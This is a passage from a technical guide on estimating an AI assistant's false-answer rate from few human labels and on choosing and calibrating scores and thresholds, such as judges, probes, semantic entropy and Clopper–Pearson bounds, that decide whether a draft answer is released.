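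Having few human labels causes problems even when the judge is good, and the number of *wrong* answers among them often matters most. At a 3% error rate, 200 labeled answers include about six wrong ones. If the judge catches five of the six, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Arawjo's software, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen may be enough for quality scores that vary from item to item, but at a 3% error rate, almost two in three sets of 15 labeled answers would include no wrong ones. Feng and colleagues also warn that the normal approximations behind their method may lose precision when failures are rare.

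Labeling extra answers from those the judge flagged would make its sensitivity look too high, because wrong answers that it missed would be underrepresented, unless the team weights the labels to undo the selection. Flagged answers are more often wrong, but having more wrong answers in the sample improves the estimate only slightly. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between right and wrong answers. For the team's judge and 200 labels, the rule gives about 44 wrong answers and 156 right ones, where a random sample contains 20 and 180. By their variance formula, this would narrow the interval by only about 2%. An even split would widen it by roughly 17%, because it leaves too few right answers for measuring the false-alarm rate.

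The two 2026 comparisons seem to disagree about which method is better because they sample their labels differently. Chen and colleagues draw theirs at random from the traffic they want to measure. Lee and colleagues also consider labels from traffic with a different accuracy. In their simulation, the live accuracy was 50% and the accuracy in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, while Rogan–Gladen was not.

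The team would run into this problem if it reused old labels after improving the assistant. Suppose the true rate falls from 10% to 4% and the judge now flags 8% of answers. PPI subtracts the old average error of 2.5 points and gives 5.5%, while Rogan–Gladen gives 0.03/0.75 = 4%. PPI is wrong here because the judge's average error depends on the share of answers that are wrong.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate avoids this problem only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may not. Fiedler had two judges grade answers by two small models to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the figures were 0.53 and 0.18. On mathematics questions, the gaps between the two models were much smaller and could have been due to chance. A judge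 that performs well on one model's mistakes can thus be nearly useless on another's. Adding a gate can also change the judge's error rates, because the gate removes the errors that are easiest to spot.

A team can avoid most of this by labeling a new random sample of current traffic each time it reports a rate, in which case PPI++ is the better choice. Reusing old labels with the Rogan–Gladen correction takes less labeling, but the team should first check on some new labels that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Dropbox takes a similar precaution, with staff labeling a sample by hand every few weeks and changing the judge's prompt or model when its grades drift from theirs, according to Kulkarni and colleagues. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report how often the judge and the staff agree.

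### How many labels a 3% rate needs

Suppose now that the rate to be measured is 3%, as it is per question once the example's gate is in place, and that the team relies on human labels alone. The 95% intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better than the textbook formula when errors are few:

| Human labels | Wrong answers found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.1% to 4.3% |
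| 4,000 | 120 | 2.5% to 3.6% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many labels, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. With 200 labels, the team couldn't tell a 3% rate from a 6% one. Small samples also make some popular methods unreliable. Based on simulations, Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. These intervals are calculated by resampling the data many times to see how much the result varies.

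A judge helps less at a 3% error rate than at 10%. With 1,000 labels and unlimited judge grades, PPI++ narrows the margin from ±1.1 points to ±0.9, while ordinary PPI widens it to ±1.4 and Rogan–Gladen to ±1.9. The judge is as sensitive and specific as before, but most of its flags are now false alarms. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its grades and the human ones is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The squared correlation for the team's judge is 0.46 at a 10% error rate and 0.24 at 3%.

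The Rogan–Gladen correction has stricter requirements. A formula by Lee and colleagues implies that, at a 3% rate, a judge must correctly classify at least 97% of right answers and at least 97% of wrong ones before it improves on the human labels used to calibrate it. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for that benchmark, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

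Some teams need only show that the rate is below a ceiling. Feng and colleagues convert the ceiling to the judge's scale and then lower it to allow for sampling error. If the true rate were exactly at a 5% ceiling, the team's judge would flag 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 8.75% of answers. With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 judge grades, the allowance lowers the pass mark to about 7.4%. An assistant with a true rate of 3% gets 7.25% of its answers flagged on average, so it would pass a little under 60% of the time. A test using only the 1,000 human labels would pass it more than 90% of the time. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, their test beat human labels alone only with capable judges, and versions of PPI usually did better than their test.

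The published figure should come with its interval and enough detail for a reader to judge both. Fiedler's checklist includes the correction method, the number and source of the labels, the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J*, each with its interval, and the sources of random variation that the main interval covers. For the assistant, one entry might read: "In October, 3.0% of questions got a false answer (95% interval 2.1% to 4.3%). We drew 1,000 questions at random and used only human labels (kappa 0.67). The interval covers sampling error but not labelling mistakes."

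## Choosing the score that decides whether an answer is released

Some scores compare the draft with the retrieved documents, while others estimate how unsure the model was when it wrote the draft. A team can compare candidate scores on the same labelled answers it uses to measure its error rate, checking how well each score separates right drafts from wrong ones. The gate in the example of 1,000 questions catches 70% of wrong drafts and blocks 8% of right ones, which is better separation than many published scores can achieve.

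### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Choosing which answers to release requires a score that discriminates, which even a perfectly calibrated score may not do.

Suppose a score gives every draft 0.90, the assistant's average accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated because 90% of the drafts are right, but a threshold of 0.90 or lower releases all 1,000 drafts, and a higher one releases none. A second score gives 0.965 to the 858 drafts that the example's gate releases and 0.507 to the 142 that it withholds. This score is also perfectly calibrated, because these values are the shares of right drafts in the two groups (828/858 and 72/142), and any threshold between them reproduces the gate.

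The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both properties:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on the average accuracy and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 here. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each score value lies from the average. It is zero for the constant score. For the second score it is

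0.858 × (0.965 − 0.9)² + 0.142 × (0.507 − 0.9)² = 0.026,

which lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.064.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. If the second score were 0.3 too low for every draft, the team could lower the threshold by 0.3 and release the same drafts as with a corrected score. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets half its answers right. Scoring every answer 0.5 gives no calibration error but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Scoring right answers 0.75 and wrong ones 0.25 gives a calibration error of 0.25, but a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly.

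Most studies report discrimination as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores of right and wrong drafts follow two bell curves of equal width, a gate that blocks 8% of right drafts would catch roughly 25% of wrong ones at an AUROC of 0.7, 41% at 0.8 and 66% at 0.9. The gate in the example would need an AUROC of about 0.91 to catch 70%.

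### Checking the draft against the documents

The earliest check happens before the system drafts an answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the retrieved passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 test cases. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 87% to 96%. A good sufficiency check should stop the question about whether the 20 days include public holidays, which a similarity score tends to let through.

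A model can still misread passages that are sufficient to answer the question. Withholding every answer that fails the sufficiency check would also discard many correct ones, because the strongest models Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. In their tests, combining sufficiency with the model's own confidence raised the share of correct answers among those released by up to 10%.

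Other scores come from checking the draft itself. An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. A token-level detector marks the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the documents don't support. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM (an open-source project for running language models), describes HaluGate, a pipeline that combines the two.

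HaluGate works in three steps. A small classifier first decides whether the prompt calls for facts, so that the system doesn't check poems or computer code. The detector then reads the source material, the question and the answer, and marks unsupported stretches of the answer. Finally, an entailment model compares each marked stretch with the source. It discards the mark if the source supports the text, and otherwise reports either a contradiction or an unverifiable claim.

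| Step | Median delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the prompt | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extract the source material | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Detect unsupported tokens | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Compare with the source | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

These delays are short compared with the several seconds a model may take to write an answer, and HaluGate runs on ordinary processors. But the totals seem to apply to short sources. Elsewhere in the post, vLLM puts detection time at about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens of source material and 365 ms for 16,000.

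Accuracy is a bigger concern. The detector alone misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false alarms. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of flags that are justified, is 59%. The entailment step can remove false alarms but can't catch hallucinations the detector missed, and vLLM gives no F1 for the complete pipeline. If the same miss rate held for whole answers, the pipeline couldn't reach the example's 70% catch rate. The prompt classifier is right 96.4% of the time, but it adds some misses when it misclassifies factual questions.

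In vLLM's sample configuration, HaluGate only attaches a warning to the response for other software to act on. If the operator changes that setting to "block", HaluGate withholds the flagged response.

### Faithful answers from wrong documents

All these checks treat the documents as true. Biswas and Vernier, in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, say explicitly that an answer is faithful if it agrees with the retrieved context, and that checking the context is a separate problem. Even a groundedness score that made no errors would therefore pass the false "20 days" from the old page. That page also passes the sufficiency check, because Joren and colleagues deliberately allow for passages that contain a wrong answer.

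In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answers questions from stored conversations. They found that 37.6% of its answers were wrong, but counted only 20.2% as unfaithful under a strict definition. At least 17% of the answers were therefore wrong without counting as unfaithful, which suggests how common such errors can be. Some of them probably came from searches that found only part of the relevant history.

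The model that writes the answer can't reliably detect a bad document either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small open models on passages in which the researchers had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, and found that prompting the models to abstain did not solve the problem. To catch the stale page, a score has to use information from outside the retrieved passages, such as a register of current policies or the page's expiry date.

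### Judges

A judge model reads the question, the passages and the draft answer. Biswas and Vernier, at Datadog, prefer judges to small classifiers because small classifiers begin to fail when the context is long and the answer involves several steps of reasoning. They prompt the judge to list every disagreement between the context and the answer, quoting both. A second, smaller model puts the list into a fixed format, and ordinary code turns it into a verdict. The operator can choose whether to flag only contradictions or also unsupported claims.

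The wording of the prompt affects which errors a judge makes. Biswas and Vernier tested two prompts with GPT-4o on RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers that people checked against their sources. Their own prompt caught 83% of the hallucinated answers, and 79% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. A prompt from the company Patronus AI caught 68%, but 91% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. GPT-4o is an old model and Datadog sells the product that resulted from this work, but the comparison shows that changing the prompt can have much the same effect as moving a threshold.

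Judges are slower than classifiers. vLLM estimates that a judge takes 0.5 to 2 seconds on the operator's own hardware and that GPT-4 takes 2 to 5 seconds, though vLLM was arguing for a faster alternative. A plain yes-or-no verdict also gives the team no threshold to adjust. The team can instead use the probability that the judge assigns to the word "True". *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) did this with nine small judges, counting a high probability as a sign of hallucination.

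### Token probabilities and self-verification

As a model generates an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Most scores based on these probabilities combine the values for the tokens in the answer. If "20" had a probability of 0.9 and "days" 0.8, their product is 0.72. Multiplying gives long answers low scores even when each token is likely, since ten tokens at 0.95 each come to only 0.60. Many systems therefore use the geometric mean, which is 0.85 for "20 days". The calculation adds almost no delay, but providers of some commercial models don't disclose token probabilities.

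These scores measure how predictable the wording is. A right answer can score low because it can be phrased in several natural ways. A number copied from the stale page is very predictable, so its score will be high.

A system can also score an answer by asking the model about it. One method, which works with any model, is to have the model write its confidence as a number, such as 0.9. In self-verification, a second prompt asks the model whether its answer is correct, and the score is the probability of "True" as the next token. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether the second prompt is worth the extra model call.

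The study used five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge consists of hard reasoning questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod compared self-verification with two scores from the first pass, one that averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and one that adds them up. The table gives the AUROC for three of the models:

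| Model and test | Averaged | Added up | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification let Qwen 7B release 46% of its answers with errors in at most 10% of those released, compared with 33% for the added-up score and 1% for the average. On TruthfulQA, it let the model release only 0.3%, compared with 12% for the added-up score. The added-up score is also used to choose the answers, so part of its lead may come from better answers rather than better ranking. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.36 means it usually gave wrong answers a higher score than right ones.

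Rephrasing the second prompt also raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on TruthfulQA. These results all come from small models choosing between fixed options without documents, so they don't carry over directly to a workplace assistant. They are still a good reason to test self-verification on the system's own questions before adopting it.

### Agreement across samples

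A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time. Semantic entropy measures this variation by meaning, so that two phrasings of one answer count as agreement. Suppose the assistant answers the question about working abroad three times, with some randomness in its choice of words:

- "Up to 20 days a year."
- "You can work abroad for 20 days each year."
- "The limit is 30 days."

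An entailment model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The first two form one group and the third is alone, so the groups hold 2/3 and 1/3 of the samples. The entropy is

−(2/3 × ln 2/3 + 1/3 × ln 1/3) = 0.64.

The entropy would be 0 if all three answers agreed and ln 3, or 1.10, if all three differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum, which gives 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gate would withhold the answer if this score exceeded its limit. This version of entropy, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) calls discrete, needs only the text of the answers. It can take only three values with three samples and seven with five, so the team has few thresholds to choose from.

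*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question and no documents. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the probability of "True" and 0.69 for both a classifier on the model's internal states and an entropy that ignores meaning. The models are now outdated. The method can group answers incorrectly. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and reported a hallucination.

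The method works only if errors vary from sample to sample. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it to TruthfulQA, where models tend to repeat the same misconception, and found an AUROC of 0.58. Classifiers that used the models' internal states reached 0.77 to 0.92. Retrieval probably makes the problem worse, because every sample is generated from the same passages. If the search finds only the stale page, all three answers are likely to be 20 days, which would make the entropy zero.

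Repeated sampling also increases compute, by 5 to 10 times according to Biswas and Vernier. Running the samples in parallel limits the delay, and researchers have trained classifiers to approximate semantic entropy from a single pass.

### Probes on hidden states

For each token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. It adds almost no delay, since the model has already computed the hidden states. But the team needs graded answers to train the probe and access to the model's internals, which most commercial models don't provide.

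Subramani and colleagues trained probes for six models and measured how useful the resulting decisions were, on a scale where 1 means trusting every right answer and rejecting every wrong one. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best probes averaged 0.83, while the models' raw probabilities averaged 0.72. For the riskiest decisions, where only answers very likely to be right should pass, the scores were 0.80 and 0.54. But on summaries of scientific papers, the best probes scored 0.78 and simpler baselines scored 0.77.

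A probe trained on one set of questions may do badly on others. It also can't detect that a figure on a page is out of date unless something in the page or the model's earlier training indicates it.

### How many answers each score can release

AUROC does not measure how many answers a gate could release at a given accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured that number directly in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They work for Egen AI, the consulting firm that funded the study. They tested gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, which correctly answered 81% of 10,705 validation questions. They trained a probe on about 75,000 other answers, graded automatically.

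They also trained text-only models, which convert the passage, question and answer into lists of numbers and predict correctness from those. This needs no access to the answering model. A further candidate was Laya, a small ready-made model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. For each score, the researchers found the threshold at which the released answers reached a target accuracy:

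| Score | AUROC | Average calibration error | Released at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only model (best at 95%) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

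At the 95% target, the probe released about 590 right answers and 31 wrong ones per thousand questions. It caught about 84% of the wrong answers and blocked about 27% of the right ones. It released roughly three to four times as many answers as either of the next two scores, although its AUROC is only 0.08 higher. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but meeting a strict target depends on the highest-ranked answers, which still included wrong ones under the other scores.

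The three scores with the smallest calibration error released almost no answers at 95%. Stated confidence took only 8 values across all the answers, and the judge's score took 13, mostly close to the average accuracy. The probe's scores were generally too low, but Alves and Vermeersch corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores to probabilities. This reduced the average calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking.

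Even the judge helped somewhat at a laxer threshold of 0.5. It released about 87% of answers, and 87% of those were right, up from 81% without a gate. Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of score. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when the researchers averaged it over only the answer, but 0.64 when they included the surrounding explanation and formatting.

The probe did much worse on unfamiliar questions. On six other datasets, the model got 65% of its answers right. With the threshold kept at 0.5, the accuracy of the answers the probe released fell from 95% to 88%. When the researchers chose a new threshold on the new answers to restore 95% accuracy, the probe released 20.7% of them and no other score released more than 0.4%. This is a best case, because they chose the threshold on the same answers they used to measure it. The drop comes partly from the harder questions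 and partly from a change in the scores, and it isn't clear from the data how much each contributed.

Over 98% of the validation questions came from SQuAD, which pairs each question with a passage that contains the answer. The gate was therefore never tested on missing or outdated documents, and mostly had to detect misreadings. Only 164 questions came from TruthfulQA, too few to rank the scores on that dataset. The judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, so its 0.5% is weak evidence of what a stronger judge could do.

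### Stronger judges on answers from documents

Parchiev and colleagues tested stronger judges on whether an answer was supported by its passage. They used the question-answering part of RAGTruth and SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that adds questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge, no training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
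| Qwen3-4B as judge, no training | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, trained on labelled answers | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Best probe | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Best small entailment-style classifier | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Best uncertainty score | not tested | 0.69 |

Here the trained judge performed best, and GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat the probes without any training labels. The probes were at a disadvantage on RAGTruth because they read the answers through Qwen3-4B, which had not written them. On SQuAD 2.0 they read the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers and still did worse. The best of the nine judges in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, a 9-billion-parameter model, also did well on two of three datasets, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.86, and scored 0.79 on the third.

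So the low rank of the judge in Alves and Vermeersch's study probably reflects its size and how they obtained its score more than a general weakness of judges. But these newer tests measure whether the passage supports the answer, and none gives the share of answers that a gate could release at 95% accuracy. Their labels are also uncertain. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed both the original labels and labels from language models, and the researchers concluded that fixed benchmarks are a limited test of hallucination detectors.

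### Combining scores

A system can combine scores that miss different errors. In the system that answers from stored conversations, Parchiev and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to check whether the retrieved material was enough to answer the question and whether it supported the draft answer. With neither check, 62.4% of answers were right.

| Check | Right among released answers | Questions without an answer |
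|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency alone | 72.5% | 21.2% |
| Groundedness alone | 68.8% | 20.0% |
| Both | 79.3% | 35.9% |

With both checks, users would see about 51 right and 13 wrong answers per hundred questions, instead of 62 and 38. The checks would withhold about 25 wrong answers and 11 right ones, but about a fifth of the released answers would still be wrong.

The wrong answers in the team's own labelled sample are the best guide to which score to try first. If the model mostly misreads good passages, a groundedness detector or judge is a natural first choice. If the passages often lack the answer, a sufficiency check will help more. If most errors come from outdated pages, the team should repair the index before it spends money on scoring. The team should then compare candidate scores at the false-block rate it can accept, using labelled answers not used to train them.

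| Score | What it needs | Added delay | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval sufficiency | Question and passages | One model call before drafting | Misread passages, wrong documents |
| Entailment or token-level detector | Passages and draft | 76 to 162 ms for HaluGate, more with long sources | Faithful answers from wrong documents |
| Judge | Passages and draft, usually a second model | Roughly 0.5 to 5 seconds | Faithful answers from wrong documents, unless it can consult other sources |
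| Text-only classifier | Passages, draft and graded answers | One pass of a small model | Errors unlike those in its training data |
| Stated confidence | The model's text | A few extra tokens | Most confident errors |
| Self-verification | Probability of the next token | One short extra call | Misconceptions that the model also accepts on review |
| Token probability | Probability of each token | Almost none | Predictable wording, such as figures copied from a wrong page |
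| Agreement across samples | Several answers to the same question | Little if run in parallel, but 5 to 10 times the cost | Errors that every sample repeats |
| Probe | Hidden states and graded answers | Almost none | Errors unlike those in its training data |

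## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

The system ranks draft answers by score and releases those above the threshold. A team can set the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against that of a deferral, or by choosing a maximum error rate that it wants to be able to defend. Both methods need labelled drafts, and the threshold stays valid only while new questions resemble those in the labelled set.

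### The risk-coverage curve

To draw the curve, the team sorts its labelled drafts by score, highest first, and works down the list. After each draft it calculates the coverage so far and the share of wrong answers so far, which is the error rate per released answer (the "risk"). The list must include drafts that the current gate withholds, or the curve stops at the current threshold. For the 1,000 drafts in the example, six points on the curve might be:

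| Threshold | Right released | Wrong released | Coverage | Errors per released answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 2 | 30.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.90 | 560 | 6 | 56.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.80 | 740 | 16 | 75.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.70 | 828 | 30 | 85.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.50 | 873 | 60 | 93.3% | 6.4% |
| None | 900 | 100 | 100% | 10.0% |

The gate described so far uses the threshold in the 0.70 row. A team that must answer at least three quarters of questions can choose the 0.80 threshold and expect errors in about 2% of released answers. Drafts that barely pass the gate are wrong more often than the average released answer. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 releases 102 more drafts, of which 14 (13.7%) are wrong.

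A threshold's numerical value does not show how many answers the system will withhold. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had 11 models list the information a question requires and rate their confidence in each item from 0 to 1. The system answered only if the average rating reached the threshold. On 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 lowered average coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, while the next step, to 0.90, lowered it to 87.6%. The error rate among released answers fell from 11.5% to 11.2% and then to 10.3%. When scores are bunched like this, a team learns more by testing thresholds that release 90%, 80% and 70% of drafts than by testing round-number thresholds.

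### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs *W* and a deferral costs *D*, which covers a colleague's time and the employee's wait. A right answer costs nothing. If a draft has probability *p* of being right, releasing it costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Releasing is cheaper than deferring when

(1 − *p*)*W* < *D*, which means *p* > 1 − *D*/*W*.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections for machines that recognise printed characters. With a loss of *W* = 10 for a wrong answer and *D* = 1 for a deferral, the threshold is 0.9. This threshold matches the nine-point penalty in Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme because, compared with deferring, a right answer reduces the loss by 1 and a wrong one increases it by 9. If a deferral is as bad as a wrong answer, the system releases every answer.

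The 0.9 applies to each draft separately. It doesn't mean that 10% of released answers will be wrong, since most of them are well above the threshold. In the example, the drafts scored between 0.80 and 0.90 are right 94.7% of the time (180 of 190), so they are worth releasing. Those scored between 0.70 and 0.80 are right 86.3% of the time, so they are not. The total costs confirm this:

| Threshold | Cost of wrong answers | Cost of deferrals | Total |
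|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 434 | 494 |
| 0.80 | 160 | 244 | 404 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 142 | 442 |
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

With wrong answers weighted this heavily, the example's gate is slightly too lenient. If a wrong answer were only five times as bad as a deferral, the rule would require a probability of 0.8, and 0.70 would be the best threshold in the table.

The example's score is not calibrated, since drafts scoring in the 0.80s are right almost 95% of the time. A team that applied the rule's 0.9 directly to this score would end up with a total of 494 instead of 404. The team has to either convert scores to probabilities before applying the rule, for instance by Platt scaling, or find the threshold that gives the lowest total on the labelled drafts.

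Terven and colleagues measured how much the conversion matters. They scored each gate with a version of the cost rule that gives zero for always abstaining, and set the required probability at 0.65 and then 0.85. When the gate used the model's raw estimate of its own correctness, it released 71.0% of answers to trivia questions, 35.7% of those were wrong, and the average score was −0.075. They then fitted a calibration curve to 500 graded answers, which produced the weaker of the two gates described earlier. It released 20.2% of answers, 23.0% of those were wrong, and the average score rose to 0.024. Both gates ranked the answers identically, so the whole improvement came from calibrating the estimates.

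The calibration did not hold on a different set of questions. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, the system used the same curve and released 10.7% of answers, of which 63.6% were wrong. Even the version of the model trained to recognise correct answers scored −0.012, which is worse than abstaining every time. Exact-match grading was part of the problem. When the researchers corrected some grades by hand, the score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the gate helped or harmed.

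Operators can also use the rule to check whether an existing gate is worthwhile. At Şenol's strictest threshold, an average of 31% of the abstentions avoided a mistake, and the other 69% were what Şenol calls lost value. Those abstentions are worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as an abstention.

### Bounding the error rate

Many teams can't quantify the harm of a wrong answer, but they can name the highest error rate they will accept. Choosing the point on the curve that just meets this target is risky because the curve comes from a sample. On another 1,000 drafts, the 0.70 threshold might release 40 wrong answers instead of 30.

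The remedy is to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate and require that bound to meet the target. In the simplest case, the threshold is fixed before anyone looks at the labels, and none of the *n* released answers is wrong. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 149 answers. So a team needs 149 released answers with no errors to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below 2%. With one error it needs 236 answers, and with two it needs 313.

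A good gate can easily fail this test. A gate with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of showing no errors in 149 answers, so a team that expects some errors should plan for a larger sample.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the calculation to any number of errors. It is the highest error rate at which a result as good as the observed one would still have a 5% chance. In the notation of Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, with *k* errors among *n* released answers and a permitted failure probability of δ, it is

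BetaInv(1 − δ; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*),

a function that most spreadsheets include. Hoeffding's bound is simpler, but much looser when errors are rare. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/2*n*) to the observed rate, which for 149 answers without an error gives 10% instead of 2%.

For the example's thresholds, the Clopper–Pearson bounds are:

| Threshold | Wrong / released | Observed rate | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
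| 0.95 | 2/302 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 6/566 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.80 | 16/756 | 2.1% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 0.70 | 30/858 | 3.5% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 0.50 | 60/933 | 6.4% | 7.9% | 8.5% |

If the target is 5%, 0.70 is the most permissive threshold whose 95% bound meets it. No threshold in the table could support a claim of 2%, even though two have observed rates near or below 1%.

### Trying many thresholds

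Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. A team that checks 20 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes therefore has 20 chances to accept a threshold that passed by luck. If the checks were independent and every threshold actually missed the target slightly, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. Real thresholds share most of their answers, so the chance of a false pass is smaller than that, but the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

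*Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) tries every distinct score in the calibration set as a threshold and keeps the passing one with the most coverage. Because it uses a separate bound for each threshold, the paper claims no finite-sample guarantee and relies on results from held-out data instead.

The crudest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among the candidate thresholds. With five candidates, each has to pass at 99% confidence. In the example, this raises the bound at 0.70 to 5.2%, above the 5% target, so the team has to use 0.80 and loses ten points of coverage.

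Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. The team fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, from strict to permissive, and tests each at the full 95% confidence level. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. In the example, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 pass and 0.50 fails, so the team keeps 0.70. The procedure needs no correction because it can select a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds follow.

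Choosing settings through such corrected tests is called Learn-then-Test. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the fixed-sequence version. They fit the score and propose thresholds on one half of their labels, then run the tests on the other half, so no label is used for both. *I-CALM* (2026) offers a choice between Bonferroni, which is more conservative, and a fixed-sequence method with several starting points.

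Fixed-sequence testing must stop at the first threshold that fails, a rule that is easy to overlook. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a fixed list of thresholds with the Bonferroni correction. In their experiments they drop the correction and cite fixed-sequence testing, but their published algorithm tries every observed score and continues after a failure, which their proof does not cover. Stopping at the first failure would end their sequence immediately, because it starts with a single released answer, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate is then at least 95%. A workable sequence has to start at a threshold that releases a few hundred answers.

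### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods assume that the calibration answers and the next live answer are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The next answer is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration answers.

This gives a very simple rule for errors per question. With *n* labelled drafts and a target of α, choose the most permissive threshold at which

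(wrong drafts released + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

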